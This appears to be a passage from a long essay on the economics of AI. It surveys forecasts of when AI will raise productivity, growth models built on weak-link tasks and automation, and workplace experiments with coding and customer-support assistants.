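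Even so, they expect generative AI to make a noteworthy contribution to the *level* of labour productivity. They also warn that part of recent growth came from earlier AI, such as the systems that match products to customers at Amazon, and that if those gains are running out, generative AI will have to replace them before it can raise growth above its recent rate.

### AI as "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the slow-payoff position its best-known name in 2025 with *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and reject the view, shared by some who welcome AI and some who fear it, that it is a new species with its own goals. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, they expect the use of AI to lag decades behind its invention.

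Many readers took the essay to mean that AI would stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They suggested that anyone who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. Their argument is about how fast people and organisations change, so the remarkable progress of AI models during 2026 does not refute it. But slow change now has to account for more of the delay in AI's payoff than it did when the models were worse.

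In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to announce a research organisation and restate their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. In their view, many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, while defenders of existing professions and rules do the opposite. They want more people to take both seriously.

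Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. They agree with sceptics that AI may find drugs faster but that clinical trials still take years, whereas some enthusiasts expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly every disease quickly. They then ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by testing drugs partly in computer simulations. On this view, the length of the delay is partly a choice, so "decades" is a forecast of what will happen if institutions do not reform.

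They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could invalidate any forecast based on electricity. They doubt that this is close because, much like Acemoglu, they distinguish tasks with a checkable answer from open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This was a first round of tests on models that are improving quickly, and they plan to repeat it.

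The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, reaches a similar conclusion in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology). He argues that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have large effects because firms had to reorganise around them. He counts four periods since 1900 when share prices and enthusiasm for automation boomed together. Three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the fourth to end soon.

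Hanson says he does not follow the technical details of this boom and does not need to. That protects him from being carried away, as he believes he was in the 1980s, but it also means that nothing AI does could change his forecast until it shows up in national statistics. In the essay he argues against the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to spread faster because people can get it over the internet and use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that making money from AI takes far more than that, and that many firms have found it hard.

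### How far the comparison with electricity holds

McAfee has a point about the equipment. According to David, the long delay was mainly due to manufacturers owning buildings full of shafts and belts that still worked. An insurance company that wants to use AI already has the computers and the internet connection. AI suppliers have to build new data centres, much as electricity suppliers had to build power stations. Without the largest cause of the earlier delay, the delay for AI should be shorter, perhaps much shorter.

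Unlike motors, AI may also help firms adopt it. An AI agent can write the software that links a firm's old databases, or draft new procedures and training material. Acemoglu, who doubts most large forecasts, said that agents might change his estimate by making applications easier to build.

Firms still have to decide who does what. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (his abbreviation for modern AI models), cites a survey in which only 1% of firms described themselves as mature users of AI, and he blames managers' reluctance to abandon old ways of working. The spread of earlier AI supports his explanation. Baily and colleagues note that the internet giants were using machine learning at scale around 2010, while other firms began to catch up only around 2018. The giants had been built around digital systems and had little to reorganise. So even a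 technology that needs no new buildings took most of a decade to reach firms that were organised differently.

DeLong also describes a problem that electricity did not create. If everyone writes three times as fast, everyone has three times as much to read. People who spend more than three-quarters of the day writing save time, and everyone else loses it. A firm that gives its staff a writing assistant and changes nothing else could therefore end up worse off. Unlike in a J-curve, it would have no hidden asset to produce gains later.

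The history helps least in predicting when AI will pay off, because the answer depends on the starting point. David measured the computer's delay from the memory chip and microprocessor of 1969–70, which makes it about 25 years, while Baily and colleagues start in the late 1940s and get 50. Electricity took about 40 years from its first use in factories. Counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, these lags would put AI's payoff between the late 2040s and the early 2070s. The payoff could come in the 2030s if the count starts with the first useful machine learning.

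The examples are also biased. Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies because they eventually paid off, and they leave out technologies that looked similar at first and then disappointed. The examples are therefore not evidence of how often technologies with slow early returns eventually pay off.

### What would count against a J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' theory predicts bad figures now and good ones later. That prediction alone could excuse any weak result, but their formula also requires particular conditions to hold.

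First, the hidden investment has to exist. Reorganisation takes people's time, so firms should be able to say who is doing it. If most of them have bought AI subscriptions but moved nobody to redesigning the work, unlike the imaginary firm, which moved ten people, they have no uncounted asset that could explain their weak results.

The investment also has to be large enough, and it has to keep growing. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much uncounted investment in AI would explain the whole slowdown in US growth, about 0.55 points a year. For 2017 they got $107 billion, or 2.7 to 4.1 times what companies were then visibly spending on AI. They found this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years. Yet a steady $107 billion a year would reduce measured growth only in the first year, because after that both years being compared would omit the same amount. To reduce measured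 growth by half a point every year, firms would have to add roughly another $107 billion of uncounted investment each year.

Differences between firms should appear before the national figures change. Firms that reorganised early should be pulling ahead of similar firms that bought the same AI but changed nothing else. If the two groups still look alike after five years or so, a lack of reorganisation was not what held back the gains. If the firms that changed nothing else make the large gains, AI is not following the path of electricity, and the payoff could come much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor or Hanson expect.

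Finally, the curve should turn once AI investment grows more slowly than the stock of AI capital that firms have built up. Measured productivity should then begin to overstate true productivity. Nobody knows when that will happen, but it will be visible in the investment figures. If investment slows and several years pass without a rise in productivity, the reorganisation was worth less than it cost.

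## The case that the large gains come only with near-complete automation

A factory owner who had put a motor on every machine by 1925 still needed people to load the machines, inspect the parts and find customers. Jones, Korinek and other growth economists think this remaining human work limits the gains from a new technology, because output depends on many tasks at once and the tasks left to people hold back production even when machines do the others perfectly. If these economists are right, AI that could do half of all work would be worth far less than half as much as AI that could do all of it.

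### Complements and weak links

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose translation becomes 10% cheaper relative to legal advice. If the elasticity is 2, firms buy roughly 20% more translation relative to legal advice, and translation takes a larger share of their spending. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only about 5% more, and its share shrinks. Tasks with an elasticity below one are complements. At zero, more of one task is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

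Growth economists usually combine tasks with the following formula, in which Y is output, Xᵢ is the amount of task i, aᵢ is its importance and σ is the elasticity:

Y = (sum of aᵢ × Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative, so a task done in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the sum. Output therefore depends mainly on the scarce tasks, and it stays finite even if every task but one is unlimited.

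A scarce task that holds back the rest is a weak link. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) describes a recent case. On the Sunday before Thanksgiving, the system that calculates the weight and balance of Delta's aircraft failed, delaying more than 1,000 flights. The calculation costs an airline very little compared with fuel or pilots, but no aircraft takes off without it. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on the idea of weak links, partly because of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after a rubber seal failed.

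More often a weak link just slows the work down. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### A worked example

Imagine an economy with 100 workers and ten equally important tasks, with ten workers on each. Every worker does one unit of any task per day. The elasticity is 0.5, which makes output the harmonic mean of the ten quantities:

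output = 10 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/X₁₀)

At the start there are ten units of every task, so output is 10 ÷ (10 × 1/10) = 10.

Now suppose AI does five of the tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. Those five drop out of the sum, because one divided by infinity is zero. If the fifty workers who used to do them stop working, there are still ten units of each of the other tasks, and output is 10 ÷ (5 × 1/10) = 20. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has twenty workers, and output is 10 ÷ (5 × 1/20) = 40.

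For any share s of tasks that becomes free, the multiples are:

- if no worker moves, output is multiplied by 1/(1−s)
- if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by 1/(1−s)²

The square comes from two gains, fewer weak links in the economy and more people working on each one that is left. The last column of the table shows the result if AI does its tasks at a tenth of the old cost instead of for free.

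| Share of tasks AI does | AI is free, no worker moves | AI is free, workers move | AI costs a tenth as much, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 8.1 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 10 |

If AI is free and workers can move between tasks, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. All the tasks are equally important, so the difference comes entirely from how few are left for workers to do.

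The example makes strong assumptions. Workers who lose one job are immediately just as productive in another, AI uses no chips or electricity, and land and raw materials never run short. Nobody invents new tasks, and the elasticity is the same whether AI does a tenth of the work or nine-tenths. The last column relaxes only the assumption about the price of AI. The later tasks are still worth more than the early ones, but automating the final tenth now raises output by about half instead of without limit.

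The example also implies larger gains from partial automation than its use in this debate suggests. If half of all tasks became free and output quadrupled over thirty years, annual growth would be about 4.7 percentage points higher during that period. Partial automation adds little only if the elasticity is well below 0.5, AI remains expensive, or displaced workers find nothing useful to do.

### Unlimited software

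Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the "no worker moves" version to real shares of the economy. For any elasticity σ, the multiple is:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If every task that software now does became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, by 0.7% if it is 0.25 and by 6% if it is 0.75. Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that infinite software would make the economy just 2% richer.

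The calculation is good evidence that an enormous improvement in one activity need not transform the economy, but it is a weaker guide to the effects of AI that writes software. The 2% comes from the publishing industry, which includes software firms, so it excludes the programs that banks and hospitals write for themselves. More importantly, the calculation assumes that software will do only the things it does now. A bank with unlimited programmers would also write programs for work its clerks now do by hand, and each of those programs would remove another weak link.

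Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work in unlimited quantities, and they put that work at a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, they get a gain of 18%. According to Conversable Economist, Jones's later journal essay gives a gain of 19% from replacing half of all inputs. The formula produces that result at an elasticity of 0.2, which is the value in a later version of the paper, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

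Both figures assume that displaced cognitive workers produce nothing afterwards, because the formula holds everything else fixed. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, automating half of all inputs would raise output by about 138% at the same elasticity of 0.2. Not all accountants will become good electricians, so the likely gain lies somewhere between 138% and the figure without reallocation. Since the elasticity is the same in both cases, the difference between them depends mostly on whether displaced people find useful work.

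### When machines can build the workforce

These calculations concern the level of output. The argument that AI could raise the *growth rate* without limit goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

In an ordinary economy, machines pile up faster than workers. If a country doubles its machines but has the same workforce, output rises by only about a quarter, because people have to operate the extra machines. Suppose instead that machines can do every task, including building and repairing other machines. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and the growth rate is:

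growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out

In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the United States invests a fifth of its output, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. With those numbers, a fully automated economy would grow by 3% a year, about as fast as the actual US economy. So automating everything with machines no more productive than today's would not speed up growth.

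Doubling the productivity of machines raises output once in the ordinary economy, but in the automated economy it raises the growth rate from 3% to 11%, and a second doubling of productivity raises it to 27%.

The machines improve through research, which people now do. New ideas tend to get harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more researchers, and the size of the population limits how many there can be. If machines can also do the research, a country can build more researchers. More output then pays for more research, which improves the machines and raises output faster. In the equations, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy could do that, because something the equations omit, such as energy or land, would limit growth first.

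Aghion and colleagues also showed that the process stops if some essential task stays with people, because growth then eventually depends on how quickly that task improves, however fast everything else does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result by saying that growth remains bounded by the sectors that are hard to improve.

### How much work AI has to take over, and which

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI can do steadily more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough work is extremely complex, people always have something to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, AI eventually passes it. Output then no longer depends on the number of workers, and wages collapse.

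In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall earlier if AI takes over tasks faster than the economy builds capital, because too many people then compete for the remaining work. Resources that cannot be reproduced, such as minerals, slow growth and make the fall in wages worse, since their owners collect more of the income. Korinek and Suh simulate AI that reaches the limit within about twenty years and a faster version that takes five. They present these as scenarios and do not claim to know which is likely.

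A second dispute is over whether large gains require AI to automate all work or only research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research institute Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research is a small part of the economy and that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work. They also argued that researchers run experiments, handle equipment and supervise staff as well as reason, so an AI system that could replace them entirely could probably replace most other workers too. Both soon left to help found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the claim.

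*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, advances in one research field help the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation that automates all software research but only 5% of work in other sectors, this happens within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation spreads quickly enough.

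The two papers differ on how much progress better software can produce before further gains require something else, such as a new chip factory or a year of laboratory results. The six years come from a simple simulation that assumes software research is completely automated. Erdil and Barnett's point that researchers do many kinds of work is a reason to doubt that full automation will happen early. If it does, that would undermine their own conclusion, because research would have been automated well before ordinary work.

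### An economy in which machines do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) takes the end point of the other papers as a starting point. The paper assumes that people have learned how to do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that the amount of computing power keeps growing.

He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and advancing science, must keep expanding for the economy to keep growing. Accessory work can stay at its present level while everything else grows, without becoming very expensive. His suggested examples of accessory work are fine dining, the arts and possibly academic economics.

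Restrepo proves that computers eventually work on every bottleneck, although people may still do some of that work too. If only people worked on a bottleneck, it would stay the same size while the rest of the economy grew, so assigning some computing power to it would become worthwhile. Some accessory work may stay entirely human, since there are already plenty of people to do it.

In the long run, output is:

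output = A × (computing power + computing power that it would take to replace the human workers)

A is the output that one unit of computing power produces. Human work and computing power now add to each other instead of multiplying each other, which changes how the gains are shared. Suppose 100 units of computing power could replace all the country's workers, and the country has 100 units. Workers then produce half of output. When computing power grows to 10,000 units, output is about fifty times larger, but workers still produce the same amount as before and get about 1% of the total. Wages equal the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. They do not fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, tends to zero.

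In Restrepo's model, growth settles at a pace set by the growth of computing power, even when computers do the research. Growth can explode in the model of Aghion and colleagues because a richer economy builds more machines, whereas Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If data centres can build data centres, Aghion and colleagues' assumption is the better one, and growth is explosive again.

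Going by his estimates, the changeover would also take time. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so today's capacity would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, in a world of eight billion people. Many jobs need far less computing than a whole brain, but even if we knew exactly how to build human-level AI, it would not replace most workers until there were many more chips.

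*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges Restrepo's first assumption. If computers and robots cannot do even one essential physical task at any price, people will always be needed. If computing power is limited, people will keep working even if automating such a task is possible but very expensive. Restrepo responds to doubts of this kind by arguing that enough computing power can make up for any weakness, and gives the example of an AI therapist that is always available and never tired. This argument is more plausible for therapy than for physical work such as plumbing.

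### What automation has contributed since 1950

Most of this work is theory, but Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has mattered in the past and used the result to simulate the future. They have revised the paper several times and published it through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026. The figures below come from the March 2026 version unless otherwise noted.

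They use official US data on output, capital and labour in private business from 1950 to 2023, along with data for agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. In their model, output comes from many complementary tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, and firms use a machine or a person for each task, whichever is cheaper.

No official statistic measures the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it with Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching and summarising sources. For each industry, the tool listed a hundred or more tasks that the industry had needed since 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, the automated share in private business rose from about 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of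 the remaining human tasks each year.

They also assume that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, are easy to automate, while walking and picking things up, which evolution refined in people over millions of years, are difficult to automate. Tasks that are hard for people use a lot of labour, so those tend to be automated first.

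Their central equation splits growth in total factor productivity into two parts:

TFP growth = growth that would happen anyway + capital's share of income × (rate at which machines improve − rate at which people improve)

For private business, annual growth breaks down as 1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. People have hardly improved at individual tasks (the −0.1%). Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, would be much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950. Nearly all the growth came from handing work to machines, which improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

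They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving but only on the tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that firms spend almost nothing on them, and by 2023 capital's share of income is about zero, compared with 42% in reality. Further improvements then add almost nothing to growth, so the second part of the equation falls to about zero. TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a loss of 87% of all TFP growth since 1950.

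The 87% loss shows why the tasks that machines have not reached matter so much, but the estimate depends on the assumed elasticity. The loss is 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% with an elasticity of 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. Within single industries, with automation frozen in 1987, the loss ranges from 20% for computers to 57% for motor vehicles.

The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's result is the estimate of how many tasks machines took over. When they halve the automation rate, the machines' lead in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they report no figure for lost growth in that case. In the January version, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and found that essentially all productivity growth would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950. In *Past Automation and Future AI*,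 written after a talk in February, Balsinde summarised their answer as around half. Automation has probably driven a large part of growth since 1950, but the evidence does not support a number as exact as 87%.

### Two simulations of the future

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that research drives automation. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more research. They simulate this feedback loop under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

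If machines continue to improve as they have in private business, growth rises very slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. In the January version, the gain by 2060 was 19%.

In one simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential task must always be done by people. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, twice the US average, so it is already unrealistic in its first year.

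Each simulation has three possible endings. In the first, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the second, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, and growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the third, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so we cannot tell from today's economic data whether full automation lies ahead.

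A single number, which Jones and Tonetti call the degree of increasing returns, decides whether growth explodes. A rough version is:

(rate at which people improve + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ current growth rate

Growth explodes if this number is above 1 and settles at a finite rate if it is below 1. It is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. The slow case is just below the threshold, and even there growth eventually approaches 19% a year, though only in the very distant future. A forecast this close to the threshold is sensitive to the elasticity. In the rough formula, with everything else unchanged, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the slow case from about 1 to 1.3, which is explosive, while lowering it to 0.2 moves the slow case to about 0.9.

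### The uncertain elasticity

Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Nearly all estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one. One survey puts the average at 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of automating more tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower still.

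The second argument is that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% after 2000, even though computing became vastly cheaper and firms used much more of it. With an elasticity above one, the share should have risen. It did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7%, which their model can explain if computers were taking over new tasks faster than they were becoming cheap. The same evidence will eventually exist for AI. If AI's share of income keeps growing as AI gets cheaper, either it is taking over new work quickly or the elasticity is higher than they think.

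Neely reports Jones and Tonetti's calculation that a tenfold gain on tasks worth 1% of GDP adds less than 1% to output, while a tenfold loss on the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68%. The formula gives a loss of 68% at an elasticity of 0.2, 39% at 0.3 and 8% at 0.5. If it is hard to believe that a failure in 1% of the economy would cut output by 68%, then a higher elasticity is more plausible, and partial automation should bring larger gains.

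The right elasticity may also depend on the time period. An airline whose weight-calculation system fails has few alternatives that day, but over ten years it could install several independent systems. An elasticity that fits a one-day breakdown is therefore too low for a forecast to 2060.

Lashkari, Li and colleagues, in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, doubt that a constant elasticity of substitution is enough. They study computer vision, where a firm pays once to train a system and then a little for each use, so AI suits large firms before small ones. In their model, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above one and later falls below it. Jones and Tonetti measure the elasticity between tasks instead, so both results can be true. But if the elasticity between labour and AI does fall in this way, assuming a constant one could understate the early gains from AI and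 overstate the later ones.

Jones tells audiences that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have only modest effects. If no workers move between tasks, output rises by a factor of 1.6 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2, but by a factor of 6.7 when it is 0.5, which is hardly modest.

### Working around a bottleneck

Firms can avoid paying for a slow task without automating it. Grocers once kept goods behind a counter and paid assistants to fetch them. Supermarkets moved the shelves to where customers could fetch the goods themselves. If firms redesign work in this way, a weak link may be less permanent than a list of today's tasks suggests.

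Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related objection to the simulations. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, the reward is highest for speeding up the slowest task, so inventors would concentrate on it. Coey also notes that the model leaves out AI that specifically improves AI and has no category for digital workers, whose numbers a firm could increase by buying chips.

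Coey's proposals list things to model but are not yet a forecast. Jones and Tonetti could also reply that their data already include redesign, since the history they measured includes supermarkets and inventors working on bottlenecks. Their model treats an invention like self-service as a new procedure for an old task. So the objection works only if AI makes redesign faster than it used to be. It might, because an AI agent can test many new ways of organising work at little cost, but no one has measured this yet.

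The tasks that resist automation may not all be weak links. Jones and Tonetti mention some that people may still do for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. In their model, every task is essential. In Restrepo's terms, some of these could be accessory work, since the economy could keep growing without more football matches. Rewiring is different, because a growing economy needs more buildings and cables. The case for slow growth is therefore strongest for physical work that other production depends on, and much weaker for work that people prefer humans to do.

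### Whether past automation is a guide

Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but rejects the historical record they use as its input. It argues that earlier machines each did one thing, so every new task needed a new invention and a long tail of tasks resisted automation. AI that learns many tasks can automate the remaining ones much faster. The blog expects robots that do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It adds that the elasticity stops mattering once humans no longer do the weak-link tasks.

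The data support the first step of this argument. Jones and Tonetti's figures end between 2017 and 2023, so their estimates of past automation miss most of AI's recent progress. Jones's essay, which Huxiu translated into Chinese, cites the evaluation group METR on how long a software task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. That length rose from about 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by mid-2026.

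The argument is weaker for robots than for software, because Bayesian Investor assumes the pattern in cognitive work will hold for physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after vehicles first completed the desert race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Driving is also one of the most heavily funded physical tasks, and many others have not received billions in funding.

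Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation allows for a break with the past, but the growth explosion still takes decades. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within ten to fifteen years and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. That would still be more than double the American average of the past 150 years, and far more than Acemoglu expects.

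According to Huxiu, Anthropic approached Jones when his essay was already in proof, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. The essay's argument that weak links will delay the largest gains for decades does not obviously serve an AI company's interests, since its investors may be counting on machines that replace most labour much sooner.

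## What AI does to output in workplaces and firms

People usually finish individual tasks faster with AI, yet few of the firms that employ them report higher output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual productivity gain at 20% to 60% in controlled studies and 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces, with outliers at both ends. The workplace gains are unsurprisingly smaller, because researchers running a controlled study give everybody a task that suits the tool, whereas people at work also have tasks that AI does badly.

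The range mostly describes older AI. METR (2026) notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier.

### Support agents and programmers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents could use or ignore the suggestions. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. An earlier version of the paper gave 14%, the figure Acemoglu used.

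Most of the gain went to newcomers. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no assistant. The evidence suggests that the assistant spread the best agents' methods to others, so the best agents had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports signs that AI can even disrupt the way top performers work. A call centre that constantly trains new staff therefore has more to gain than a firm whose people have done the job for years.

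*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports the largest field experiments on programmers, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Each company gave a random group access to an assistant that suggests the next lines of code. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true gain could be less than half that or much more. The researchers measured tasks mainly by counting pull requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit for approval. A developer can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller packages.

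Both assistants are now old technology. The support tool predates ChatGPT, and the coding tool finished a programmer's lines, while the agents of 2026 take on whole tasks. The experiments also compare having AI with not having it, so they cannot show how much a better model adds. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) makes this point and reports no increase in work done with higher-scoring coding models.

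### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR's best-known trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterward, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about a fifth.

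The setting may explain part of the slowdown, because these developers already knew their code well and needed less help than a newcomer would. The tools also dated from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI today. But the developers were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated AI's effect on work they had just finished, which is a reason to distrust any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

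METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In the results, published in February (METR, 2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which would let them finish about 22% more tasks per hour, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

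METR distrusts these figures because by late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI, and METR thinks the true time savings were larger than it estimated.

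Because a timed experiment had become so hard to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR attributes this gap to AI changing which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual, for a project that had little need for one.

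Even the lower figure may be too high. The respondents put their own gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but the developers METR timed in that period were working more slowly with AI. The two groups are different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. METR's own staff, who knew about the misjudgement in the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

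Fewer experiments have tested AI agents outside programming. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, revised October 2026), Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads with either another person or an AI agent, and the teams produced 11,024 ads. People working with an agent made 50% more ads each, and independent raters scored their text higher. The result is near the top of the range for controlled studies, and making ads suits AI well. Ju and Aral also ran the ads on X, where the ads drew about five million views. This is a better test than most laboratory studies attempt.

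### How a gain shrinks between the task and the firm

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them writing code. An AI tool lets her write the same code in five hours, a 100% productivity gain on that task. The table traces this gain through four steps, using invented but ordinary numbers.

| What happens | Extra hours' worth of finished work | Gain in her weekly output |
|---|---|---|
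| AI halves the ten hours of coding, and she fills the time with other work | 5 | 12.5% |
| Checking the AI's code takes two hours | 3 | 7.5% |
| One of the remaining hours goes on work that nobody needed | 2 | 5% |
| Half of the extra work waits for a colleague's approval | 1 | 2.5% |

If programmers account for a fifth of what the firm produces, its output rises by 0.5%.

The largest loss comes at the start, because coding fills only a quarter of her week. In most jobs, AI affects an even smaller share of the work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of about 117,000 businesses. Among firms whose staff used generative AI, 65% used it for three kinds of task or fewer, most often writing and editing. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers, who estimated that AI saved them only about 3% of their time.

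Checking AI output takes time because AI makes mistakes that only someone who understands the work will notice. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research that found open-source projects accept most of the changes submitted by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but nearly half only after a person has revised them. Another study it cites found that most AI-generated changes get no human review. Skipping the check saves time, but the errors may take longer to fix later. Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

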